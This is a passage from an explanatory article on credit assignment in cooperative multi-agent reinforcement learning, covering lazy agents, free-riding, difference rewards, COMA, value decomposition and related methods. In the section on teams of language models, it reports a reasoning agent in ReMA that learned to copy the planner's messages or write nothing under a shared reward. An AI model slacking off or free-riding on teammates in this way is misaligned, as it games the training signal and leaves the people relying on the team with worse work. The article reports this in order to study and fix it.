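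They began with hand-written rules. In Predator-Prey, four agents hunt two prey on a 14-by-14 grid, and a capture takes at least two agents. Every capture gives each agent a reward of 5, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. An agent keeps credit for a capture only if it could see a prey just beforehand. In Lumberjacks, four agents cut down trees, some of which may need several agents at once. The reward is 5 per agent per tree, and the penalty is 0.1 per step. Both tasks reward captures or felled trees instead of arrivals, and the agents share the sum of all rewards and penalties, so no agent bears a penalty alone.

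Over six runs, independent learners without the causal factor failed to reach a good reward in Lumberjacks. Learners with the factor eventually matched QMIX, which trains the agents centrally, but took longer.

Pina and colleagues then trained a neural network to infer the causal links from recorded successful episodes, and compared its judgements with the rules:

| Task | Correct | Wrongly credited | Wrongly denied credit |
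| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predator-Prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft combat, 3 agents | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft combat, 5 agents | 87% | 12% | 1% |

Wrongly crediting an agent does limited harm, because the agent then learns from the ordinary team reward. But these figures measure agreement with the rules, and the rules are crude. The Predator-Prey rule, for example, credits an agent that watches a capture without taking part. In a navigation task, a rule based on what an agent sees could also make the opposite mistake. An agent that backs out of a corridor may be out of sight of its teammates by the time they arrive, so the rule would deny it credit for the most useful thing it did.

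In one StarCraft task, five agents fight one enemy, and the team earns reward for damage and for winning. Only two of the five ordinary learners ever fired, but all five did when the neural network assigned credit. But Pina and colleagues acknowledge that in these modified tasks the team may not need every agent. If two agents can beat the enemy, the other three lose little or nothing by wandering around, so their idleness isn't evidence of failed learning.

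### How to tell free-riding from laziness

If the reward formula contains no private cost, an agent cannot be free-riding deliberately. If it contains one, the designer can remove the cost or share it across the team, then continue training. A free-rider should start to contribute, while a lazy agent may not. This test can mislead if the cost discouraged the agent from practising early on, because a free-rider that never learned the skill will look lazy. Training a new team from scratch without the cost helps to distinguish the two.

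Replacing the idle agent is more direct. Put in a competent agent, such as a scripted one, keep the teammates as they are, and record both the team reward and the newcomer's payoff after private costs:

| Team reward | Newcomer's payoff after costs | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | No change or lower | The team didn't need another active agent |
| Higher | Higher | The original agent was lazy |
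| Higher | Lower | Free-riding pays |

With d = 0.8 and c = 0.1, a competent newcomer in a team of four raises the fraction reward by 0.2 and gets a payoff 0.1 higher than the idle agent it replaced. The idle agent could have earned more by working, so laziness is the better explanation. In a team of 20, the reward rises by 0.04 and the newcomer's payoff is 0.06 lower than the idle agent's. If the teammates have adapted to an idle partner, they may need further training before the comparison is fair.

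Simply removing an agent is less informative. Ayvaz and colleagues estimate the reward the other vehicles would receive if one disappeared, which is useful for assigning credit. But removing an idle agent that isn't in the way doesn't change the others' reward, whatever made it idle, so the estimate can't show whether the agent was free-riding.

### Lazy agents in teams of language models

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. The two take turns, and training assigns every turn the same signal, based on the final result. Neither agent incurs an individual penalty, and the team produces a single answer, so there is no fraction of successful agents.

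Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of its messages and checking how much the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero. The agent often copied or summarised the planner's messages, or wrote nothing. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. The difference is only three problems, but training should have improved accuracy.

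The cause differs from the one Sunehag and colleagues described because it doesn't require one agent's exploration to disrupt another agent. ReMA's training formula divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. When a short and a long conversation earn the same reward, the short one usually has more effect on the policy, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be short. The two agents also shared weights and differed only in their prompts, so sharing weights does not always prevent laziness.

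Removing the division only partly solved the problem, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for messages that influence later steps and another that teaches the reasoning agent when to start over. Together, these changes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 51.97% to 58.43%. Single-agent training had reached 55.08%, so the original two-agent team did worse than a single agent.

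Other recent work borrows terms from human group psychology for effects that don't come from a shared reward. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studies "cognitive loafing", in which language models reason less independently when their prompt indicates that they are part of a group. This effect occurs without training on a team reward. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is named after an early finding that people's individual output falls as their group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the answers of thirty debating models were only as diverse as those of about 1.2 independent models on multiple-choice questions, and 1.8 on open-ended maths. The models gave largely the same answers, which can happen without any of them reducing its effort.

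## Why is a shared reward hard to learn from?

Even an agent that keeps trying may not find out which of its actions help, because the fraction reward also depends on what every other agent does. Suppose an agent in a team of 100 tries a new route and the reward rises from 0.48 to 0.53. The new route may be better, but if each agent gets home about half the time, five extra arrivals could easily be chance. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared reward.

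A shared reward is hard to learn from because it is noisy, even when it is right on average. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) makes this point about teams of language models in which only one selected answer earns a reward. Giving that reward to every agent pushes each one in the right direction on average, but each update also includes noise from all the other agents, which has to be averaged out over multiple episodes.

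### Comparing two actions

Suppose each of N agents arrives independently with probability p. One agent chooses between two actions, one of which raises its own chance of arriving by d and doesn't affect the other agents. The expected fraction reward R then differs by d/N between the two actions. A single arrival has variance p(1 − p), so R has variance p(1 − p)/N.

The agent tries each action in n episodes and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is the square root of 2p(1 − p)/(Nn). For the true difference to equal two standard errors, we need

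$$\frac{d}{N} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{Nn}} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; n = \frac{8p(1-p)N}{d^2}.$$

With that many episodes, the better action has the higher average about 98% of the time. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.2:

| Team size | Effect of the action on R | Standard deviation of R | Episodes per action, fraction reward | Episodes per action, individual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
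| 10 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 50 |

R varies less as the team grows, because lucky and unlucky arrivals cancel out, but the effect of one agent's action on R shrinks faster than that variation does. Multiplying the reward by N doesn't help. In the team of 100, it raises the effect from 0.002 to 0.2 and the standard deviation from 0.05 to 5, so the effect is still 1/25 of the standard deviation.

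All 100 agents can experiment in the same episodes because each agent's random choices are part of the noise for the others. The team needs about 10,000 episodes in total, rather than 10,000 per agent, to compare two actions for every agent.

The formula is sensitive to both of its simplifying assumptions. If arrivals are correlated, as when a jammed door delays everyone, the number of episodes needed is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two arrivals. In a team of 100, a correlation of 0.1 raises the number from 5,000 to 54,500. But actions that help teammates are easier to evaluate. When A backed out of the corridor and missed its own goal, arrivals rose from one to three. In a team of 100, an action that adds two arrivals takes only about 50 episodes to evaluate. Noise therefore obscures small improvements in an agent's own route much more than it obscures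 the effect of blocking a corridor.

### Formal results on team size

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid this growth? Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it can't in the worst case. In their hard example, each of n agents chooses once between two actions. One action gives a local reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the algorithm has to find out which is which for every agent. It sees only the average of the local rewards, which has the same form as the fraction reward. To reliably get within 0.05 of the best average, any algorithm needs at least

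$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

trials on some task of this kind.

The proof is a counting argument. An average of n zeros and ones can take n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different reward histories, and the algorithm can end up with at most that many policies. But there are 2^n possible tasks, one for each way to assign the right actions, and any one policy is nearly right for only a tiny share of them. With too few trials, the algorithm can't produce enough different policies to cover all the tasks.

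The bound is weak for small teams. It requires only 7 trials for 100 agents and about 2,800 for 100,000 traffic lights. Bagnell and Ng give 100,000 days of experience for the traffic light example because they leave out the constant and the logarithm. A central controller could solve the task in n + 1 trials by switching one agent at a time. Agents that experiment independently need more because they don't know what the others chose. With d = 1 and p = 0.5, the formula above gives 2N episodes per action. The theorem adds that the requirement grows almost linearly with the number of agents for every algorithm that sees only the average reward.

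If the algorithm also sees each agent's local reward, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. Bagnell and Ng assume for this result that each agent directly influences a limited number of neighbours, that the algorithm knows which ones, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough. The algorithm then estimates how the environment works and plans for the best team average. The objective is still shared and the local rewards serve only as information, so the agents don't become selfish. In a navigation task, the designer has to record who arrived to calculate R, so the information needed for local rewards usually exists.

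*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) gives upper bounds on the number of samples needed by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If the agents don't affect each other at all, the bound grows roughly as N³ when every agent learns from the summed reward, and as N² when each agent ignores rewards it couldn't have influenced. If every agent affects every other immediately, both bounds grow as N⁴. The analysis assumes smooth policies and a known map of who can influence whom. These growth rates aren't directly comparable with the linear growth above, because they describe how many samples are sufficient rather than how many are necessary, and because the permitted error stays fixed while the summed reward grows with the team.

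Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, looked at the noise in each update. They compared updates based on the value of everyone's joint action with updates based on the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates might do. The joint version has extra variance of at most

$$(n-1)\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here ε is the most that any one agent's action can shift the expected return, compared with that agent's average action. B is an upper bound on how strongly the agent's log-probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The proof assumes exact value estimates, finite or compact sets of states and actions, and policies that vary smoothly with their parameters.

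Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, turn this upper bound into an approximate rule that variance grows linearly with N, so the number of episodes per update must grow with N too. They also observed linear growth in a controlled congestion game. The variance itself grows this way only if each teammate's influence on the reward stays the same size as the team grows, as it does when the reward is the number of arrivals. When the reward is the fraction of agents that arrive, an agent that can affect only its own arrival can shift R by at most 1/N. In a one-step task, the bound then becomes (N − 1)B²/N², which shrinks as the team grows. But the square of the useful signal shrinks faster, as 1/N², so the bound on the noise still grows in proportion to N relative to the squared signal, which agrees with the sample-size formula.

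### Teammates that are also learning

The calculations so far treat the teammates' behaviour as fixed. In training, everyone changes at once, and more episodes don't necessarily solve the problem.

Suppose an agent in a team of ten uses one action for 500 episodes, then switches to another that lowers its own chance of arriving by 0.2, while each of its nine teammates' chances rises from 50% to 60%. The switch lowers R by 0.02 and the teammates' progress raises it by 0.09, so the worse action appears better by 0.07. Alternating between the actions at random would avoid this error. However, learning agents try the actions they currently rate lower less and less often, so their estimates for those actions may date from a time when their teammates behaved differently.

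Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, saw agents lose good policies this way. They put ten agents on a 5-by-5 grid where they couldn't get in each other's way. An agent earned 20 for acting in one cell and 10 in another, and lost 1 for bumping into a wall. At every step, all agents received the sum of these individual rewards, which did not depend on the fraction of agents at a final goal. The agents used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each cell. About half found the best policy early. When the rest caught up, the early learners' performance dropped sharply because their teammates' new earnings had changed the reward they were learning from.

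The remedy that Chang and colleagues tested treats the shared reward as the agent's own reward plus a drifting background:

$$g_t = r(i_t) + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + z_t,$$

where i_t is the agent's current cell and z_t is random noise with mean zero. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity, estimates the two parts, and the agent learns from r alone. Seven of the ten filtering agents learned the best policy and the other three a slightly worse one.

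This is a model with experiments, not a theorem about how learning time grows with N. The filter is guaranteed to find the right rewards only if the background drifts as the equation describes, although the experiment shows that the method can work when it doesn't. A bigger problem for navigation is that the model has no term for helping, because the agent's own reward depends only on its own cell. If A backs out of the corridor and three teammates arrive much later, the filter will tend to count those arrivals as background, so A has little reason to back out again.

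### Late and rare rewards

An agent also has to work out which of its own actions mattered. If 100 agents each make 50 moves and receive R at the end, they have to evaluate 5,000 choices using one number. A move that clears a doorway at step 10 gets the same final score as the aimless steps before and after it, so an agent can tell them apart only by repeating the task many times.

Discounting can make this worse by changing which action is best. Return to the four-agent corridor, and suppose the team receives 1/4 as each agent arrives. A can block the others and arrive at step 10, or yield, miss its goal and let the other three arrive at step 110. The discounted returns are:

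| Discount factor | A blocks | A yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, yielding is only slightly better, so A needs many more episodes to detect the difference. At 0.98, a perfectly trained A blocks. If the team instead receives R once, at a fixed final step, discounting shrinks both returns by the same factor and yielding remains three times as good.

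Early in training, agents may have no differences in reward to compare. If ten untrained agents each reach their goals by luck once in 1,000 episodes, R is zero in 99% of episodes. A team of 100 gets a positive reward in nearly 10% of episodes, but each agent usually receives it for someone else's lucky arrival. Suppose one agent in a team of ten finds an action that raises its own chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, while its teammates average 0.15%. Detecting this improvement would take about 120,000 episodes per action, according to the formula. Designers therefore often add reward shaping.

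### Hidden gifts

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) built a task that combines delay, changing teammates and partial observability in a team of only two. Each agent has its own locked door on a 4-by-4 grid, but there is only one key. An agent sees the nine cells around it, and can move forward, turn, pick up the key, drop it or open its door. The team can open both doors within 150 steps only if the agent that opens its door first drops the key for the other. When the second agent finds the key, it can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet, so Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift.

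An agent receives 0.5 for opening a door, and both agents receive another 1.0 once both doors are open. This combines an individual reward with an all-or-nothing reward. The fraction reward would instead give both agents 0.5 for one open door and 1 for two. Under either scheme, dropping the key after using it carries no penalty and can only raise the agent's reward.

The comparison covered nine learning methods:

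- a plain policy-gradient method;
- IPPO and MAPPO, which limit how far each update can move the policy;
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which use value decomposition;
- COMA, which compares an agent's action with its alternatives;
- MAVEN, which adds coordinated exploration;
- SAF, which gives agents a learned channel for sharing information.

All of them had recurrent memory. Each ran ten times, with 320,000 episodes per run (10,000 in each of 32 parallel copies of the task). By the sample-size formula, a team of two needs only 100 samples per action when d = 0.2, so noise from a large team can't explain a failure here.

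Yet all nine methods ended with both doors open less often than agents acting at random. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping the key altogether. MAPPO and SAF learned to open individual doors but almost never passed the key on. Malenfant and Richards then gave some of the agents more information:

| Extra information | Methods tested | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All nine | All below random |
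| Whether the agent's door is open and whether it holds the key | Policy gradient, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX | All below random |
| The agent's last action | Policy gradient, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX | Only policy gradient above random |

Giving an agent its last action as input lets it record in memory that it dropped the key, and it can then connect the drop with the later reward. The order of actions also seems to matter. Policy-gradient agents did about as well when given their last eight actions as when given one, but shuffling those eight actions brought joint success close to zero.

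A shared reward is hard to learn from partly because dropping the key is useful only at the right moment and with a competent partner. An agent that drops it before opening its own door may earn nothing, and one that drops it afterwards gains only if the other agent has learned to use it. Agents can therefore learn from early experience that dropping the key is pointless. A predictable move order also mattered. Joint success almost disappeared when the agent that moved first in each step varied at random between episodes, even for policy-gradient agents that knew their last action.

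The hidden gift may not explain every failure. In a control task with one agent, one key and one door, a Q-learning agent never got above 50% success, while policy-gradient and PPO agents did better. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN build on Q-learning, so the delay between finding a key and opening a door may have been hard for them even without the need to share the key. MAPPO's failure is harder to explain this way, and Malenfant and Richards leave its cause open.

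A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made the policy-gradient agents' joint success rise faster, but a penalty for holding on to the key led them to avoid it entirely. Removing the shared reward eliminated their joint success. Removing the individual reward greatly reduced it, probably because an agent then received nothing for learning to open its own door.

Malenfant and Richards also proposed a correction to the policy-gradient update. It splits the expected return into an individual and a collective part, then adds a term for how the collective part changes as the partner's policy changes. A "self-correction" version uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, on the grounds that both agents have the same optimal policy. This version is usable when agents can't inspect each other.

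In longer runs of 26,000 episodes per copy, policy-gradient agents that saw their last action reached fairly high joint success with or without self-correction, but self-correction gave the most consistent results. LOLA, an older method that does use the partner's policy, reached similar success but learned less stably. These experiments are better evidence for self-correction than its derivation, which assumes that the episode has already succeeded and that the shared reward can be differentiated through the other agent's policy.

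Self-correction also requires the agent to distinguish individual rewards from collective ones. In the key task it can tell them apart by size, since an individual reward is 0.5 and a collective one is at least 1. An agent that receives only the fraction reward can't tell them apart, because in a team of two it scores 0.5 whether it opened its own door or its partner did.

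## How can each agent's contribution be separated out?

An agent can tell what it contributed to a score of 0.5 if it also knows what the team would have scored without it. The difference reward uses this comparison. It is the team reward minus what the team would have earned had one agent been absent or taken a default action:

$$D_i = R(z) - R(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here z stands for what all the agents did, z_{-i} for what all the agents except i did, and c_i for whatever replaces agent i's behaviour.

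### Difference rewards

In the corridor example, A can block three teammates and reach its own goal, or yield and miss it. Without A, the other three would get home, so the baseline is 3/4. Yielding then earns A 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, and blocking earns it 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. Other baselines give different numbers but the same gap:

| What the designer subtracts | A yields | A blocks | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
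| Nothing (fraction reward) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score with A removed, still dividing by four | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score with A removed, dividing by three | −1/4 | −3/4 | 1/2 |
| Score if A blocks | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A gets a reward of 0 for letting three teammates through because the team would do just as well if A didn't exist. A can still learn to let them through, since blocking earns less. The baseline doesn't depend on what A did, so it doesn't change the gap between the two rewards.

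Wolpert and Tumer call a reward "factored" if an agent that raises its own reward, with everyone else's behaviour fixed, always raises the team's too. The fraction reward is factored, and so is any difference reward with a proper baseline. They also want a reward to be "learnable", meaning that it depends strongly on the agent's own behaviour and weakly on everyone else's. In general, a reward can't be both fully factored and perfectly learnable. For example, X should go to the heavy gate only if Y does, so a reward that depends on X's choice alone will be wrong either when Y goes or when Y doesn't.

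Difference rewards are usually easier to learn from than the team reward because the arrivals of unrelated agents cancel out. Suppose the agents in the corridor belong to a team of 100, and each of the other 96 agents gets home half the time. When A yields, the fraction reward rises by 0.02, but luck among the 96 gives it a standard deviation of 0.049. If the designer replays the episode without A but with the same luck for everyone else, then subtracts the replay's reward from the original, those 96 arrivals cancel. A replay with fresh luck would instead add its own noise and raise the standard deviation to 0.069, which is worse than not subtracting anything.

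This method keeps the team's objective, but it needs a simulator that can replay an episode with one agent changed, an extra run for every agent, and a choice of default action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, compared a fixed default with the "aristocrat utility", which subtracts the average score over all the actions the agent could have taken. Their task was to pick a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out, with one agent per device. With 100 devices, agents that received the team score had difficulty learning, while those with the aristocrat utility did best and beat a simple search. With 1,000 devices, their advantage over the search grew to up to a factor of twenty. A fixed default action didn't scale nearly as well.

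### Counterfactual baselines

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the extra simulations with a critic, a neural network that estimates future team reward. Their method, COMA, gives agent i the advantage

$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s,(u_{-i},u_i')\big).$$

Q(s, u) is the critic's estimate for state s and joint action u, and π_i is the agent's policy given its history τ_i. The sum replaces the agent's action with each alternative, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose it, and keeps the teammates' current actions fixed.

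Suppose A yields half the time and the critic is accurate. The baseline is then 0.5, so yielding has an advantage of +0.25 and blocking has an advantage of −0.25. If A yields only 10% of the time, the baseline falls to 0.3 and the advantages become +0.45 and −0.05. The gap between the two advantages is 0.5 in both cases.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the training objective, even though the baseline depends on A's policy. A policy-gradient update raises an action's probability in proportion to its score. The probabilities of A's actions always add up to 1, so subtracting the same number from every action's score has no effect on the average update. COMA therefore follows the same expected gradient as ordinary training on the team reward, with less noise.

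The critic takes in the full state and all agents' actions, so COMA requires centralised training. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. To keep the critic small, Foerster and colleagues feed in the teammates' actions and have the network output one value for each action of a single agent. With ten agents and five actions each, the network needs five outputs instead of nearly ten million.

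They tested COMA in small StarCraft battles, where every unit received the same reward. This was the damage the team dealt minus half the damage it took, plus 10 per kill and, for a win, 200 plus the team's remaining health. The average win rates were:

| Team | COMA | Central critic, ordinary baseline | Better of two independent learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% | 56% |
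| 5 marines | 81% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% | 27% |

The middle column shows the gain from the counterfactual baseline alone, which was between 4 and 10 percentage points. The central critic accounts for much of the rest of COMA's lead over independent learners.

COMA changes one agent's action at a time, so it doesn't solve the gate problem. If Y takes the hall, X's advantage is still higher for the hall than for the gate. Foerster and colleagues prove only that it converges to a locally optimal policy under the usual assumptions about the critic.

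### Value decomposition

Value decomposition needs no counterfactual. It trains a separate value estimate for each agent so that together they predict the team's return. VDN, the method of Sunehag and colleagues, adds them up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,u_i).$$

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines the estimates with a neural network that also takes in the state. The only restriction is that raising an agent's estimate can never lower the total. In both methods, if each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the resulting joint action has the highest estimated total. Training needs only the team reward and each agent's observations and actions, plus the state for QMIX.

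The fraction reward does not necessarily fit VDN, even though it is a sum of one term per agent. VDN needs each term to depend on only one agent's actions. Each term in the fraction reward records whether an agent arrives, and whether B arrives can depend on what A does.

Neither method can represent the reward in the gate example, which is 1/2 if X and Y both take the hall, 1 if both go to the gate and 1/4 if they split up. If the reward were a sum of separate values for each agent, the two matching choices would have the same total as the two mixed ones, but the totals are 1½ and ½. QMIX is more flexible, but X's ranking of its own actions still can't depend on a simultaneous choice by Y that X doesn't see. In this example it would have to, because X should prefer the hall if Y takes the hall and the gate if Y goes to the gate.

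Agents can still choose well when the fit is poor. Suppose X and Y choose independently during training, and VDN finds the sum that best fits their experience. If each goes to the gate half the time, the fit ranks the gate higher and both agents choose correctly, but if each goes there less than a quarter of the time, it ranks the hall higher. In the climbing game, the best fit to random play leads the agents to a payoff of 5 instead of 11. Value decomposition trains on the team's objective, but it can select the wrong policy when one agent's best action depends on another's.

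### Credit for each goal

A designer who uses the fraction reward usually knows which agents arrived, and none of the methods so far use that information. Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018), in *CM3*, estimate a "credit function" for each pair of an agent's action and a goal:

$$Q_n(s,a^m) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t^n \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0^m=a^m\right].$$

This is the discounted future reward for goal n if agent m takes action a^m now. In the corridor, with no discounting, A's two choices have these values:

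| | A's goal | B's goal | C's goal | D's goal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A yields | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A blocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For each goal, the method subtracts the average credit over A's possible actions from the estimated value of the joint action. It then adds up the differences across goals. If A yields half the time, yielding has an advantage of −1/2 for its own goal and +1/2 for each of the other three, or +1 in total. Dividing by four gives COMA's +1/4. The objective is the sum of the agents' rewards, so it matches the fraction reward if each agent's reward is 1 for arriving. The method requires a separate reward for each goal and information about which goal belongs to which agent.

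CM3 also trains in two stages. An agent first learns to reach goals alone, and its network then gets extra inputs for dealing with other agents. This should make lazy agents less likely, because every agent can already reach goals when it joins a team.

Yang and colleagues tested CM3 on three navigation layouts where agents had to manoeuvre around each other. Each agent's reward depended on its distance from its own target rather than on whether it arrived, with a penalty for collisions. CM3 converged more than 15,000 episodes sooner than independent learners that used only their own rewards, although both reached the same final performance. COMA and QMIX, which learned from the total reward, converged to worse policies.

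The other tasks needed more cooperation. In a simulated double lane merge, CM3 and QMIX learned to cooperate, while COMA and the independent learners drove straight on. In a version of Checkers where each agent had to clear a path for the other, CM3 reached the best score 10,000 episodes before COMA and QMIX, and the independent learners did worst.

Part of this improvement came from the single-agent stage, without which CM3 learned much more slowly. When Yang and colleagues kept that stage but removed the credit function, agents quickly learned to reach their goals but collided often and couldn't sustain cooperation. Each comparison used three training runs.

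### Ignoring teammates an agent can't affect

In a fleet spread over a large building, most of the goal-by-goal credits are zero, but a learning algorithm still has to estimate them, and each estimate adds noise. In *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) remove these terms. An agent's "relevant set" consists of the agents whose expected future reward depends on its current action. If agent C is outside agent A's relevant set, C's expected future reward is the same whichever action A takes, so it acts like a baseline, and dropping it from A's update doesn't change the update's average.

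Updating each agent using only the arrivals it can influence can save a lot of training. If agent A can influence only four agents out of 100, the team size in the sample-size formula drops from 100 to 4, and detecting a gain of 0.2 arrivals takes 200 episodes per action instead of 5,000.

The relevant set can change from one step to the next. Two cars on a collision course belong in each other's sets, but they can drop out once they have passed. Freed and colleagues estimate the set using a critic with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each agent's state and action when predicting another agent's reward. If A's weight in the prediction of C's reward falls below a small threshold, A's update leaves out C's reward. The threshold rises from zero to 0.01 over the first 15,000 episodes, so that the critic has time to learn before it starts excluding agents.

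The experiments compared this method with COMA, learners that used the sum of all rewards, and selfish learners. In one task, 30 agents formed pairs, and each earned reward only when its partner moved closer to its goal. Selfish agents made little progress because their actions had no effect on their rewards. Decoupled learners reached a higher reward than those using the summed reward, and did so sooner. COMA learned faster still but was unstable. Late in training, the decoupled updates had less than a tenth of the variance of the summed ones.

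In another task, agents crossed to the opposite side of a square. They earned reward for getting closer to their goals, and a collision penalised everyone except the two agents that collided. Decoupling was slightly better than summing with one team of eight, and its advantage was much larger with three teams of eight, where a collision affected only the colliding agents' own team. This fits the theory, since each agent could then ignore two thirds of the others.

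Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, added partial reward decoupling to MAPPO and reported better results than MAPPO, QMIX and COMA on several tasks, including StarCraft II. They also introduced a version for environments that give only a shared reward. They explain the improvement by saying that the variance of an update grows roughly linearly with team size. This is true if errors in the different agents' terms are uncorrelated. But their upper bound allows for perfect correlation, and with equal variances it grows with the square of team size, so decoupling could help even more than they suggest.

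Their best version multiplies each teammate's term by an attention weight instead of keeping or dropping it. This is more likely to distort the objective. For example, A will block the corridor if it gives its own arrival full weight and each of the other three arrivals a weight below 1/3.

### Counting rewards from the first possible influence

Partial reward decoupling either keeps or drops all of a teammate's future reward. Le and Ta also take timing into account. Suppose A makes a choice at step 10 that can't affect E, through a chain of other agents, until step 40 at the earliest. E's rewards before step 40 can't result from that choice, so A's update should leave them out even if E's later rewards count.

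They represent these influences with a dependence graph, which has a link from agent j to agent i whenever j can affect i's next state. The links can change as agents move. The first meeting time T_ji is the number of steps before j's influence can reach i, directly or through others, and it is infinite if this never happens. The part of agent j's policy gradient that comes from i's rewards is then

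$$\nabla_{\pi_j}J^i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E\left[\nabla\log\pi_j(a_0^j\mid s_0^j)\sum_{k\ge T_{ji}}\gamma^k r_k^i\right].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient without the rewards that agent j couldn't have influenced, and it has the same expected value. It requires individual rewards and a correct graph.

The savings depend on how quickly influence spreads. Le and Ta define Γ_j^i as the largest expected value of γ^{T_ji} over all times and policies. It is 1 if j can affect i immediately and close to 0 if it takes a long time. Adding this up over all i gives Γ_j, which is at most N, and adding up Γ_j over all j gives Γ, which is at most N². Their theorem says that the dependence-graph method needs at most

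$$O\left(\frac{N\,\Gamma\,\max_j\Gamma_j\,R_{\max}^4\log(N/\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^4\log(1/\gamma)}\right)$$

samples to reach a point where the expected squared gradient is of order ε². R_max is the largest local reward in one step. For the standard policy gradient, N³ replaces NΓ, so the graph lowers the bound by a factor of N²/Γ.

If a team of 100 consists of separate groups of four whose members affect each other immediately, Γ is 400 and the bound falls by a factor of 25. If every agent can affect every other agent, but only after 200 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 makes Γ about 1,430 and the bound falls by a factor of 7. These are upper bounds, so actual training may not speed up by the same factor.

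The theorem assumes smooth policies. With one more assumption about the shape of the objective, the end point is a Nash equilibrium to within an error of order ε. In the gate example, the end point can still be the inferior hall plan.

Designers seldom know the graph, so Le and Ta also learn it from data. One model predicts agent j's action from j's state alone, and another also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the extra information makes j's action clearly easier to predict, j probably affected i, and the method adds a link.

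They tested this in Level-Based Foraging, a gridworld where agents collect food and sometimes must lift it together. The team reward was the sum of the agents' individual rewards. Compared with training on the team reward, learned graphs raised the average score over the middle half of results from 0.68 to 0.89 for IPPO and from 0.77 to 0.85 for MAPPO. The learned graphs did almost as well as a hand-made graph that linked each agent to at most two others within two cells, but they brought no improvement in SMAClite, a simplified StarCraft environment.

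### Rankings from a language model

The methods so far obtain credit from rewards that agents have received, so they have little information to use when success is rare. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, get credit from a language model instead. They describe the task and the team's goal to the model, then show it the states before and after a move. The model ranks the two states separately for each agent, according to whether that agent's action helped the team, assuming that its teammates act optimally.

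A neural network then learns a scoring function σ_i that reproduces these rankings. If o_a and o_b are agent i's views of two states, the network assigns the probability

$$P(o_a \text{ ranks higher}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sigma_i(o_a)-\sigma_i(o_b))}}.$$

An agent's reward for a move is the change in its score, σ_i(o′) − σ_i(o), or 0 if the agent stands still. If the language model ranks the same pair differently when asked again, the two scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero, so unreliable rankings do less harm.

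The task closest to navigation has two agents, two switches and a locked door. The agents must trigger both switches, and at least one agent must then reach a target behind the door. Under the ordinary team reward, both agents earned 1 whenever either triggered a switch or reached the target, and another 1 when the team finished, minus a penalty for time. So it didn't matter how many agents reached the target, unlike under the fraction reward.

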